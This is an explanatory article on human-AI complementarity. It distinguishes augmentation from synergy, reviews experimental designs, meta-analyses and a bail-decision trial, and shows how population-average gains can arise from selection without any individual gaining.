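# Human-AI complementarity: average gains across a population and gains for each individual

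## What it means for a person and an AI to decide better together

Human-AI complementarity, or human-AI synergy, occurs when a person deciding with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) does better than either would alone. In AI-assisted decisions, a program offers a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist may read an X-ray alongside a model's estimate of the chance of pneumonia, or a shop's buyer may see a suggested order before settling on next week's stock. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists run experiments on these decisions and mostly report averages over all participants.

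Such averages do not show whether anyone's judgement improved beyond both what that person could do unaided and what the AI could do. A group with AI advice can score higher on average than both a comparable group without it and the AI alone just because weaker members copy the AI and stronger members ignore it. Distinguishing this from a gain in individual judgement requires attention to which scores the experimenters compared, and whose.

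### Three scores and two standards

A case is one item to decide, such as one scan or one week's order. We compare three scores over a set of cases. The solo score is the person's performance without the AI, the AI score is the AI's performance without a person, and the assisted score is the person's performance with the AI's help. The scores can use any measure of quality, such as the share of correct answers, profit, or average error (where lower is better, so the comparisons are reversed). People who face the same cases with the same AI are compared against the same AI score, but their solo scores differ.

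*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards of success. Augmentation means that a person scores higher with the AI's help than alone. Synergy means that the person and the AI together score higher than either does alone. If a person gets 60 of 100 cases right alone, the AI gets 75, and the person with the AI's advice gets 70, there is augmentation but not synergy, because 70 is higher than 60 but lower than 75. Synergy would require a score of at least 76.

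*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) expresses synergy as two inequalities, which require the person and AI together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. An experiment that did not measure the AI alone can therefore establish augmentation at most.

Both standards are relative. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a very unskilled person and a very inaccurate AI can achieve synergy by being less bad together than either is alone. The yes-or-no verdict also leaves out the size of the gain and the time and effort it took.

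### Where the stricter standard came from

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the 2021 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, popularized the requirement that a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. The paper called this goal "complementary team performance". It challenged research on explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their recommendations, for instance by highlighting the words in a review that drove the prediction. Many papers had reported that people decided more accurately when the AI gave explanations. Bansal and colleagues compared the scores in those papers with the AI's score on its own. In each study they tabulated, the AI would have done better with no person involved.

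They then ran experiments to test for synergy when the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. When an AI is far more accurate, people can correct few of its errors, because they would get most of those cases wrong too. So the researchers picked 50 beer reviews on which their model was 84% accurate, close to the accuracy of unassisted people in a pilot, and paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence averaged 89%, compared with 82% for people working alone. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain. The group averages show real synergy, but on cases the researchers had chosen to make it possible.

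The table compares some of these results with two from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe. Every row shows augmentation.

| Task | Solo | AI | Assisted | Synergy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | no | Bansal and colleagues, earlier study |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | no | Bansal and colleagues, earlier study |
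| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | yes | Bansal and colleagues, own experiment |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | no | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | Vaccaro and colleagues |

The set-up was the same in the last two rows, and the AI was equally accurate in both. People were less accurate than the AI on hotel reviews and more accurate than it on birds. The combination of person and AI was more accurate than either alone only on birds.

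*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the idea of limited room as two thresholds in the AI's capability, assuming the person uses its advice imperfectly. The advice helps the person once the AI is above the first threshold, and the AI does better without the person once it is above the second. Synergy is possible only if the first threshold is lower than the second, and only for AIs between the two. The more the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the narrower that range.

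### Why it matters, and why people stay involved anyway

The stricter standard matters in practice because, without synergy, using the better of the person and the AI alone would do at least as well on the measured outcome. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) observes that when the AI is more accurate, a person can improve simply by always following it. It is then hard to say what the person contributes. In the example above, blind copying would have raised the score from 60 to 75, more than the person achieved by deliberating. The distinction affects how to read the field's results, because Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation but no synergy on average across 106 experiments.

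A comparison on the measured outcome can leave out other reasons to involve a person. Law or ethics may rule out full automation, in which case the relevant test is augmentation, meaning whether the person decides better with the AI than without it. Someone may also have to answer for the decision. Bansal and colleagues give readmission forecasts for doctors and risk estimates for judges as typical settings in which the AI recommends and the person remains accountable for the outcome. A person may also know things that the AI does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists' performance improved when they received contextual information of a kind the AI lacked.

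Vaccaro and colleagues also give rare but very harmful errors as a reason to keep people in radiology and bail decisions, even where the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose an AI misreads 20 scans in 1,000, including four missed cancers, and a radiologist working with it misreads 25, including one missed cancer. The AI alone is more accurate, at 98% against 97.5%. But if a missed cancer counts as a hundred ordinary errors, the AI's total is 416 and the assisted radiologist's is 124. Whether there is synergy can therefore depend on the scoring rule, and most experiments score plain accuracy. I would not read a failure on that measure as proof that the person was useless, but whoever wants to keep the person then has to name another benefit and, ideally, measure it.

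### Three experimental designs

To tell whether a particular person achieved synergy, an experimenter needs that person's scores with and without AI assistance, as well as the AI's own score. The AI's score is easy to get because the experimenter can run the model on all the cases. The two human scores are harder to get from the same person, and the common study designs differ mainly in how they obtain both.

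One study design uses different people in each condition, with one group working alone and another working with the AI. Bansal and colleagues used this design with around 100 people per condition. It allows a clean comparison of averages because nobody's answers without the AI can influence their answers with it. But each participant has only one score, either alone or with the AI. Imagine that two people working alone score 60 and 80, and two others working with the AI score 75 and 85. The average is ten points higher with the AI, but we can't tell from the data whether the person who scored 60 alone would have reached 75 or 85 with help.

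Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, face the same gap in a classroom experiment where 69 participants managed a shop's stock. Each participant played three rounds, each with a different way of working, and never managed the same product twice. For any product a participant managed, the researchers therefore observed the result either without a large language model (an AI that reads and writes text) or with its recommendation, never both. The "solo" players still saw the output of a conventional ordering formula, so "solo" means without the AI under study, not necessarily without any tools.

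In one design, each person decides some cases alone and different cases with the AI. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of chest X-ray readings by 227 radiologists, part of which used this design. Each participant in that part read 60 different X-rays, 30 with AI predictions and 30 without.

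Every person now has both scores, but the scores come from different cases, and one batch may be easier. Random assignment removes this problem on average over many people, but does little for any one of them. If each reading were simply right or wrong and a radiologist's true accuracy were 70% in both conditions, a score from 30 cases would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 12 points, so a real gain of five points for one radiologist would be too small to distinguish from chance.

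Some researchers have the same people read the same cases twice, with a long enough break to forget them. In another part of the X-ray collection, the sessions were at least two weeks apart. The nine readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* waited an average of 45 days between reading a brain scan with the AI's markings and reading it without them. This method removes differences in difficulty between batches but not the reader's own inconsistency, since a radiologist may read the same scan differently on two days even without AI.

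In a **human-first** design, the person answers, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists have long studied advice between people this way, calling the setup a "judge-advisor system". Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, trace how that research carries over to AI advisors. In a recent medical example, *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, five radiologists listed up to three possible diagnoses for each brain tumour and could revise their lists after seeing a language model's suggestions.

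Here both human scores come from the same person on the same cases, minutes or hours apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which used AIs that were each 66% accurate, could therefore count the participants whose final accuracy was higher than both their initial accuracy and the AI's. The design also records whether the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right in each case, which shows where a person's gain came from.

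Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may change the behaviour under study. Someone who has committed to an answer may think harder about the case, or may cling to that answer. Steyvers and Kumar report that answering first improved assisted accuracy in some experiments but made no difference in others, compared with showing the advice at once. The final answer also benefits from a second look, which might have corrected a few mistakes without any AI. A control group that reconsiders its answers without advice would separate the effect of the second look from the effect of the advice.

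As Baek and colleagues note, the human-first design cannot measure solo performance when each decision affects the next. A buyer who orders 50 coats this week starts next week with different stock from one who orders 80. If the buyer revises each order after seeing the AI's suggestion, the initial orders in later weeks depend on stock that the AI helped to choose, so they no longer show how the buyer would have performed alone.

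### Cases, persons and populations

Experimenters can report results for a single case, for one person over many cases, or for a population, and synergy means something different at each level.

Synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, is rarely possible on a single yes-or-no case. If either was already right, the final answer can at best match theirs, so both would have to be wrong and the final answer still right. Synergy usually appears only in results totaled over several cases, because the person can take the AI's answer on some and keep their own on others.

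Adding up one person's cases gives the three scores for that person, and it makes sense to ask at this level whether their judgement has improved. This is seldom possible with published data. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study was a single session with no feedback on the correct answers, and the median number of cases was 30. Most studies reported only average performance across trials, and Berger and colleagues ask researchers to share their data by participant and by trial.

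An average can hide substantial differences between individuals. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. On a 100-point scale, the effect of AI help on a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Some radiologists did not achieve even augmentation, since their average error was larger with AI than without it.

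Measuring gains across a population also means averaging over people, and the result can depend on whether one averages before or after choosing the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues average first, and their baseline for synergy is the human alone or the AI alone, whichever does better on average. One could instead compare each person's assisted score with the better of that person's solo score and the AI's score, then average the gains. The two procedures give different results when some people do better than the AI alone and others do worse, but the same result when everyone does better or everyone does worse.

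## The average gain across a population

Researchers calculate the population-level complementarity effect (CE) by averaging over people first and then choosing the baseline. Most published conclusions about human-AI synergy are based on the CE. A positive CE means people with the AI did better on average than both the average person alone and the AI alone.

### How to calculate it

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, define CE in terms of losses. A loss measures how far a decision falls from the correct one, so lower is better. It can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or as fine-grained as the error in an estimated house price. They average the loss over all cases for the person alone, for the AI alone and for the two together. Then:

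CE = min(average human loss, average AI loss) − average assisted loss

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. In their example of 25 cases, the person alone gets 15 wrong, the AI alone gets 13 wrong, and the two together get 9 wrong. The smaller baseline loss is 13, so CE is 13 − 9 = 4 errors, or 0.16 errors per case. If the two together had made 14 errors, CE would be −1, even though the person would still have done better than alone.

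CE can't exceed the number of errors the better side makes alone, which is 13 here, because errors can't fall below zero. Hemmer and colleagues call this maximum the complementarity potential, and the pair in their example realizes 31% of it. It helps compare studies, because avoiding four errors is a modest gain when the better side makes 13 and a nearly complete one when it makes five. Hemmer and colleagues also divide CE case by case, according to whether either side had the right answer to begin with.

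Baek and colleagues write the same quantity for scores, where higher is better, and they average explicitly over people:

CE = average assisted score − max(average solo score, AI score)

The formula now uses the larger score instead of the smaller loss, and it subtracts in the opposite order. In the example with 25 cases, the numbers of right answers are 10, 12 and 16, so CE is again 16 − 12 = 4.

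The AI's score does not have to be averaged over people, because everyone works with the same AI. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so Baek and colleagues use its expected performance, which they estimated by running the model 100 times on each of the three products in their stock-management game.

The score in that game was profit as a share of the ideal profit, which the shop would earn if it met all demand and never had leftover stock. Participants who saw the language model's recommendations averaged 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better baseline, so the CE was about 0.05, a gain of roughly 10%. A gain this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001).

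This CE is specific to one way of working. The gain disappeared in another round of the same game, with the same participants and language model, when the model placed the orders itself and participants could only send it written guidance every four periods. The average was then 0.464, slightly below the 0.482 that the model earned alone, though the gap is within the margin of error.

### The choice it informs

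CE is the right measure for someone who must choose one arrangement for everybody. Suppose a hospital must choose between having its radiologists read scans alone, having the AI read them alone, and having the radiologists read them with the AI's help. If every radiologist reads about the same number of scans, the arrangement with the best average produces the fewest total errors. A positive CE means that the assisted arrangement has the best average. A negative CE means that one of the other two does, and the hospital must compare their averages to see which.

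Most experiments give every participant equal weight in the average gain, which may not match the workplace. If some radiologists at a hospital read three times as many scans as others, the hospital should give their gains three times the weight. For the average to apply to the hospital, the experiment's participants and cases would also need to resemble its own radiologists and scans.

CE covers only the outcome the researchers measured. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluation should also consider whether people keep their skills and autonomy, and whether anyone can trace who contributed what to a decision. An arrangement with a slightly negative CE could still be the better choice on those grounds.

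### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence on earlier AI systems is the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and screened 5,126 papers. Seventy-four papers reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, as the review required. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is one comparison, such as the result of one version of the AI's help on one measure of performance.

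The experiments used different measures, so the reviewers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, adjusted slightly for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

The combinations did clearly better than people alone, with a pooled g of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two baselines, with a g of −0.23. The table breaks down the second result.

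| Experiments in the 2024 review | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Participants in decision tasks choose from a fixed set of options, while those in creation tasks produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero, but the estimate is significantly higher than the one for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in, so the person and the AI can each do the parts they are better at. In most of the decision tasks, the person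 and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

The last two rows show the sharpest contrast. Combinations beat both baselines when people alone were better than the AI alone, and fell well short when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the AI.

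But part of the contrast follows from how synergy is defined. When people are better alone, they are the baseline, so synergy and augmentation are the same comparison and any improvement on unaided work counts as synergy. When the AI is better alone, people can improve a great deal with its help and still fall short of it. In the experiments where the AI was better, its help raised human performance by a g of 0.74, compared with 0.46 where people were better, yet the result was still worse than the AI alone. The reversal therefore does not show that stronger groups gained more from the AI's help.

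The overall average is a poor guide to any particular setting, because about 98% of the variation among the synergy estimates reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The characteristics that the reviewers coded explained only some of that variation. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference. The negative sign of the average is fairly secure, since it remained when any single experiment or paper was removed, and the reviewers found no sign that journals had favoured particular synergy results. They did find signs of such a bias for augmentation, so the 0.64 may be too high.

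### Why this is a verdict on groups

The review's baseline is whichever does better on average, humans alone or the AI alone, and the other numbers behind its conclusion also describe groups. For each comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the average score and standard deviation in each condition and used them to calculate g. Each synergy estimate is therefore a CE divided by a standard deviation. The calculation does not compare any one participant's performance with and without the AI.

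The split between experiments where people were better and experiments where the AI was better is also based on averages. If the average participant scores 70 alone and the AI scores 75, the review counts the experiment as one where the AI was better, although some participants may have scored 85 without help. Because the split compares whole experiments, it doesn't show whether stronger participants gained more than weaker ones within a single experiment.

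Taking the larger of two estimated averages as the baseline also makes it slightly too high when the two are close, because chance partly determines which estimate is larger. This biases the comparison slightly against synergy. The bias is too small to explain a g of −0.54, but it could matter in a small experiment where the AI is about as good as its users.

### Newer systems

The 2024 review covers few of the generative systems that people now use most, which produce text, images or code. Its results hint at a change within the period it covered. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

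A newer synthesis by the same team does not support the hope that better AI would bring synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, searched only for studies of generative AI and had AI agents do nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The October 26, 2026 version includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

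The pattern is much the same. People with generative AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), and worse than the better baseline, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The interval for synergy overlaps with that of the 2024 review, so these figures do not show that synergy has declined.

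The synergy figure is based on much less evidence than the augmentation figure. Of 451 experiments, only 54 measured how well the AI did on its own, so the other 397 can show augmentation but not synergy. The 54 may also be unusual, since researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who do not.

Synergy was higher in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). In the 2024 review, the three experiments with a fixed division of labour had also suggested synergy, but they were too few to support a conclusion. The newer comparison is suggestive at best, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

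The automated method adds some uncertainty. A second AI agent, from a different family of models, checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But two models can miss the same errors, and the human checks used equally small samples. The synthesis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it is slow to include results on the newest models.

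### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Negative average gains could reflect how researchers run these experiments as much as what people can do with an AI. To use advice well, people have to learn when the adviser is right, which is hard if they never find out which answers were correct.

In their reanalysis of the 2024 review, Berger and colleagues coded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer, usually after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback in any condition, and those conditions accounted for 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

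The estimated synergy was slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and negative without it (g = −0.17), but neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The evidence for a difference between them is also weak. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −0.01 to 0.69.

Feedback made a larger difference where the AI explained its recommendations. In those studies, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The data favoured models with an effect of feedback here over models without one by about 21 to 1. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

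Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. Someone who sees a persuasive explanation and never learns that the answer was wrong has little reason to become more careful. This would also account for the 2024 review's finding that explanations made no difference on average, since benefits in a few studies and harms in many others could roughly cancel out.

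Berger and colleagues stress that the finding is correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so studies with feedback may have shown more synergy for some other reason. One possible reason is the choice of tasks. Bansal and colleagues chose their tasks to leave room for synergy, and their experiments, including the one with beer reviews, contributed more effect sizes to the feedback group than any other study, according to the supplement by Berger and colleagues.

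Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by adding other characteristics of the studies to the analysis. The direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. That is reassuring, but the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. I think the estimate is a good reason to run the randomized experiment, but not yet a reason to expect synergy wherever people get feedback.

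Averages over a whole session may also hide learning. If participants use the AI badly in the first 10 cases and well in the last 20, the average understates what they can do by the end. Only three of the ten feedback studies reported how people's use of the AI changed over time. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that had published case-by-case results. Participants in these studies learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

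### A trial with a judge

All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review came from laboratory or online experiments. Real decisions have higher stakes, and it is often harder to tell which ones were right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) addresses both issues with a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

After an arrest, a judge in the county decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The algorithm under study, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors about the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. The judge saw the assessment only in randomly selected cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first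 arrests and focuses on new crimes.

The judge can err by accepting a signature bond from someone who goes on to commit a new crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. Only the first error shows up in the records, because nobody sees what a person required to post bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, the researchers cannot calculate the judge's error rate, with or without the assessment.

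They can still calculate the difference between the two error rates. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases in each group, the judge accepts 600 signature bonds without the assessment, and 450 of those people stay out of trouble while 150 do not. With the assessment, the judge accepts 610, and 470 stay out of trouble while 140 do not. The judge therefore accepts 10 fewer signature bonds for people who do not stay out of trouble.

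For the second kind of error, needless bail, the researchers rely on random assignment. Apart from chance variation, both groups contain the same number of people, N, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge required needless bail from N − 450 of them without the assessment and from N − 470 with it. N is unknown, but it cancels when we subtract, so there are 20 fewer cases of needless bail with the assessment. In this invented example, the assessment prevents 30 errors in total.

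Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided a case by itself. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. Where the algorithm recommended bail and the judge accepted a signature bond, the records show who was right. They don't show this where the algorithm recommended a signature bond and the judge required bail, so the researchers work out the most and least favourable possibilities, which gives a range for the difference instead of a single figure. The range is narrow when the judge and the algorithm rarely disagree in this way.

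The assessment made no significant difference to the judge's overall error rate or to either kind of error, though the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The algorithm alone would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. The comparison was inconclusive for the other kind of error.

Whether the judge or the algorithm does better overall depends on how one weighs the two errors. The judge alone was clearly better if a needless bail requirement counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that weight, the data were inconclusive. The algorithm was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

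The trial therefore shows no sign of augmentation, let alone synergy. This conflicts with the simple reading of the 2024 review, under which an AI's advice should help whenever the human is the better decision-maker. However, the researchers used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial and present the findings as an illustration of their method. The Public Safety Assessment is also a far simpler tool than current AI systems. When the researchers gave the same information to one language model, Llama 3, it too would have required needless bail more often than the judge.

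Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether a selective policy would do better than one rule for every case. The best policy they found was to show the assessment only for some arrested people with many risk factors, which would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### What an average cannot show about its members

An organization that has to treat everyone alike can act on CE, but a person deciding whether to use the AI cannot, because the same average can come from very different individual results.

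Suppose an AI scores 80 alone, and ten people each score 70 alone. With the AI's help, eight of them score 76 and two score 84. The average assisted score is 77.6, so CE is −2.4. If an organization must choose one arrangement for everyone, it should let the AI work alone. But two of the ten people scored higher with the AI than either they or the AI scored alone, and a reader who saw only the three averages would not know this.

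The spread of the assisted scores would not identify such people either. In an experiment with separate groups, a participant who scores 84 with the AI might have scored 90 alone, so the advice would have made a strong performer worse. To find out, researchers need each person's gain over both baselines, the individual-level effect CE_i.

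## How a group can gain when no member beats both baselines

For person i, the individual-level complementarity effect is:

CE_i = assisted score of i − max(solo score of i, AI score)

Baek and colleagues show that a group can have a positive CE even when no member has a positive CE_i.

### Copying the AI and ignoring it

Their argument starts with a population in which some people score lower than the AI when working alone and others score higher. They assume that the weaker people always adopt the AI's answers, so each gets exactly the AI's score, and that the stronger people ignore the AI, so each keeps their solo score.

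Everyone therefore finishes with exactly the better of their two baselines, so every CE_i is zero. But the average assisted score is higher than the average solo score, because the weaker people score higher with the AI's help. It is also higher than the AI's score, because the stronger people already scored above the AI, so CE is positive. Baek and colleagues call this a selection effect.

Here is an example with five people and an AI that scores 70:

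| Person | Solo | AI | Assisted | CE_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 76 | 0 |

The average person and the AI both score 70 alone, and the average assisted score is 76, so CE is 6. An experimenter who reported only the bottom row's first three numbers would show clear synergy at the population level. But no one in the group beat both their own solo score and the AI's score.

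The gain depends on who copies the AI. Suppose each of the five tosses a coin to decide whether to copy the AI throughout or ignore it. Each person's expected score is then halfway between their solo score and 70, the expected average is 70, and the expected CE is zero. If instead the two strongest people copy the AI and the two weakest ignore it, the scores are 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, the average is 64, and CE is −6.

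The group can gain even if the sorting is imperfect. If person 2 also ignores the AI, the average is 74 and CE is still 4. Nobody beats both baselines, and one person scores 10 points lower than the AI would have, yet the group's average is higher than both the average solo score and the AI score.

Baek and colleagues treat the selection effect as a rival explanation that they need to rule out in their stock-management experiment. The argument shows that CE can be positive even when no member beats both baselines. Experiments are needed to test whether weaker people actually follow advice more than stronger people do.

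### A losing group with a winner in it

One member can also beat both baselines when the group as a whole does not, as in the earlier example with ten people. Suppose the AI scores 80 alone and three people each score 60 alone. With the AI's help, one person scores 85 and the other two score 70. The average is 75, so CE is −5, but the person who scored 85 has a CE_i of 5.

Averaging the individual effects also hides this person. The three values of CE_i are 5, −10 and −10, which also average −5. Averaging CE_i removes the selection effect but still mixes people who gained with people who lost.

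### Why the average individual gain cannot exceed CE

In the first example, CE was higher than the average CE_i, and in the second they were equal. CE can never be lower than the average CE_i.

To see why, take each person's better baseline, which is the larger of their solo score and the AI score. It is at least as high as either score, so its average across the group is at least as high as the larger of the average solo score and the average AI score.

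Both effects start with the same average assisted score. The average CE_i subtracts the average of the better baselines, while CE subtracts the better of the averages, which is the same or smaller. So the average CE_i can't exceed CE. If we call the difference between the two baselines the baseline gap, then:

CE = average CE_i + baseline gap

In the first example, the better baselines are 70, 70, 70, 80 and 90, with an average of 76. The better of the two averages is 70, so the baseline gap is 6, which accounts for all of CE. In the second example, the AI is better than all three people, so the average of the better baselines and the better of the two averages are both 80, and the gap is zero.

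The baseline gap depends only on the AI score and the spread of solo scores, because the assisted scores cancel when we subtract one effect from the other. A researcher could therefore calculate the gap before anyone sees the AI's advice.

If CE is larger than the gap, the average CE_i is positive, and at least one person must have beaten both baselines. If CE is positive but no larger than the gap, selection alone could explain it. Some people may still have gained, but others must have lost at least as much in total.

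The inequality also means that if a group falls short of its better baseline, its members fall short of their own better baselines by at least as much on average. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the average individual shortfall must therefore have been at least as large as the group shortfall they reported.

### How large the gap can be

When the AI scores at least as well as the average person, the baseline gap is the share of people who beat the AI multiplied by their average lead over it. In the first example, two people out of five beat the AI, by 10 and 20 points. Their average lead is 15 points, so the gap is 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. When the AI scores below the average person, the gap is the share of people who do worse than the AI multiplied by their average shortfall.

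If solo scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, we can calculate the gap from two numbers. Let s be the standard deviation of the solo scores, and let d be the distance between the AI score and the average solo score, measured in standard deviations. Then:

baseline gap = s × (φ(d) − |d| × Φ(−|d|))

Here φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and Φ(−|d|) is the share of the area under the curve that lies more than |d| standard deviations from the average on one side. For an AI above the average, Φ(−|d|) is the share of people who beat it. Adding up these people's standardized scores, each weighted by how common it is, gives φ(d). Subtracting d for each of these people leaves their lead over the AI, and multiplying by s converts that lead into points.

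| AI's distance above the average person | People who beat the AI | Baseline gap | Gap if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 0.40s | 4.0 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | 0.20s | 2.0 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 0.08s | 0.8 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2% | 0.01s | 0.1 |

The gap is the same when the AI is equally far below the average. It is largest when the AI falls in the middle of the human range, where many people could gain by copying it and many others by ignoring it. The gap almost disappears when the AI outperforms nearly everyone. CE and the average CE_i are then nearly equal, so a positive CE is good evidence that some individuals beat both baselines.

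Using an AI about as accurate as the participants, as Bansal and colleagues did for beer reviews, makes synergy more likely but also maximizes the selection effect. The distinction between average and individual gains therefore matters most in experiments designed to make synergy more likely.

The 2024 review divided each gain by a standard deviation, which makes it possible to estimate how much selection could contribute. In experiments where people alone did better than the AI, the review found synergy with a g of 0.46. If the AI had matched the average participant in all of these experiments, selection alone could have produced a g of roughly 0.4, and less wherever the AI was further behind. So selection could explain a good part of the 0.46, though probably not all of it.

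In an experiment by Baek and colleagues, CE was 0.050 and the average CE_i was about 0.019, both averaged over the three products in the game. From these figures, we can calculate a baseline gap of about 0.030, or roughly three-fifths of CE. If every participant had only matched their own better baseline, the group's CE would still have been positive, at about 0.030.

For one of the three products, 70% of the participants who worked without the language model scored no higher than the model. If their scores had followed a bell curve, the gap would have been about 0.19 standard deviations, nearly half the maximum. A group can thus still gain considerably from selection when the AI is better than most of its members.

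### Luck can look like skill

These calculations use solo scores to measure skill, but every score is partly luck. Suppose everyone in a group has a true accuracy of 70%, the same as the AI's, so the true baseline gap is zero. If each person answers only 30 cases, chance alone gives their solo scores a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the formula gives an apparent gap of about 3 points.

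The error arises because a lucky solo score raises a person's measured baseline, while an unlucky one cannot lower it below the AI score. This makes the average better baseline about 3 points too high and the average CE_i about 3 points too low. In the stock-management game, each solo score came from a single play of one product, so some of the 0.030 gap may reflect lucky guesses rather than lasting differences in skill. Longer tests would reduce this error.

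### Does selection count as synergy?

Baek and colleagues ask whether collaboration creates real synergy or "merely" lets weaker people adopt the AI's recommendations while stronger ones ignore them. There is a good argument that the second case is not real synergy. A manager who knew the five solo scores in the first example could give the work of persons 1, 2 and 3 to the AI and let persons 4 and 5 work alone. The average would again be 76 without anyone seeing the AI's advice, and three people would be free to do something else. If an arrangement without collaboration does just as well, it seems wrong to credit collaboration with the gain.

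Psychologists who study groups of people have had a similar dispute. Meslec and Curseu, in *Too close or too far hurts*, distinguish weak synergy, where a group does better than its average member, from strong synergy, where it does better than its best. CE resembles the weak standard in this respect, because its human baseline is the average person. In the example, that average is 76, well below the 90 that person 5 scores alone.

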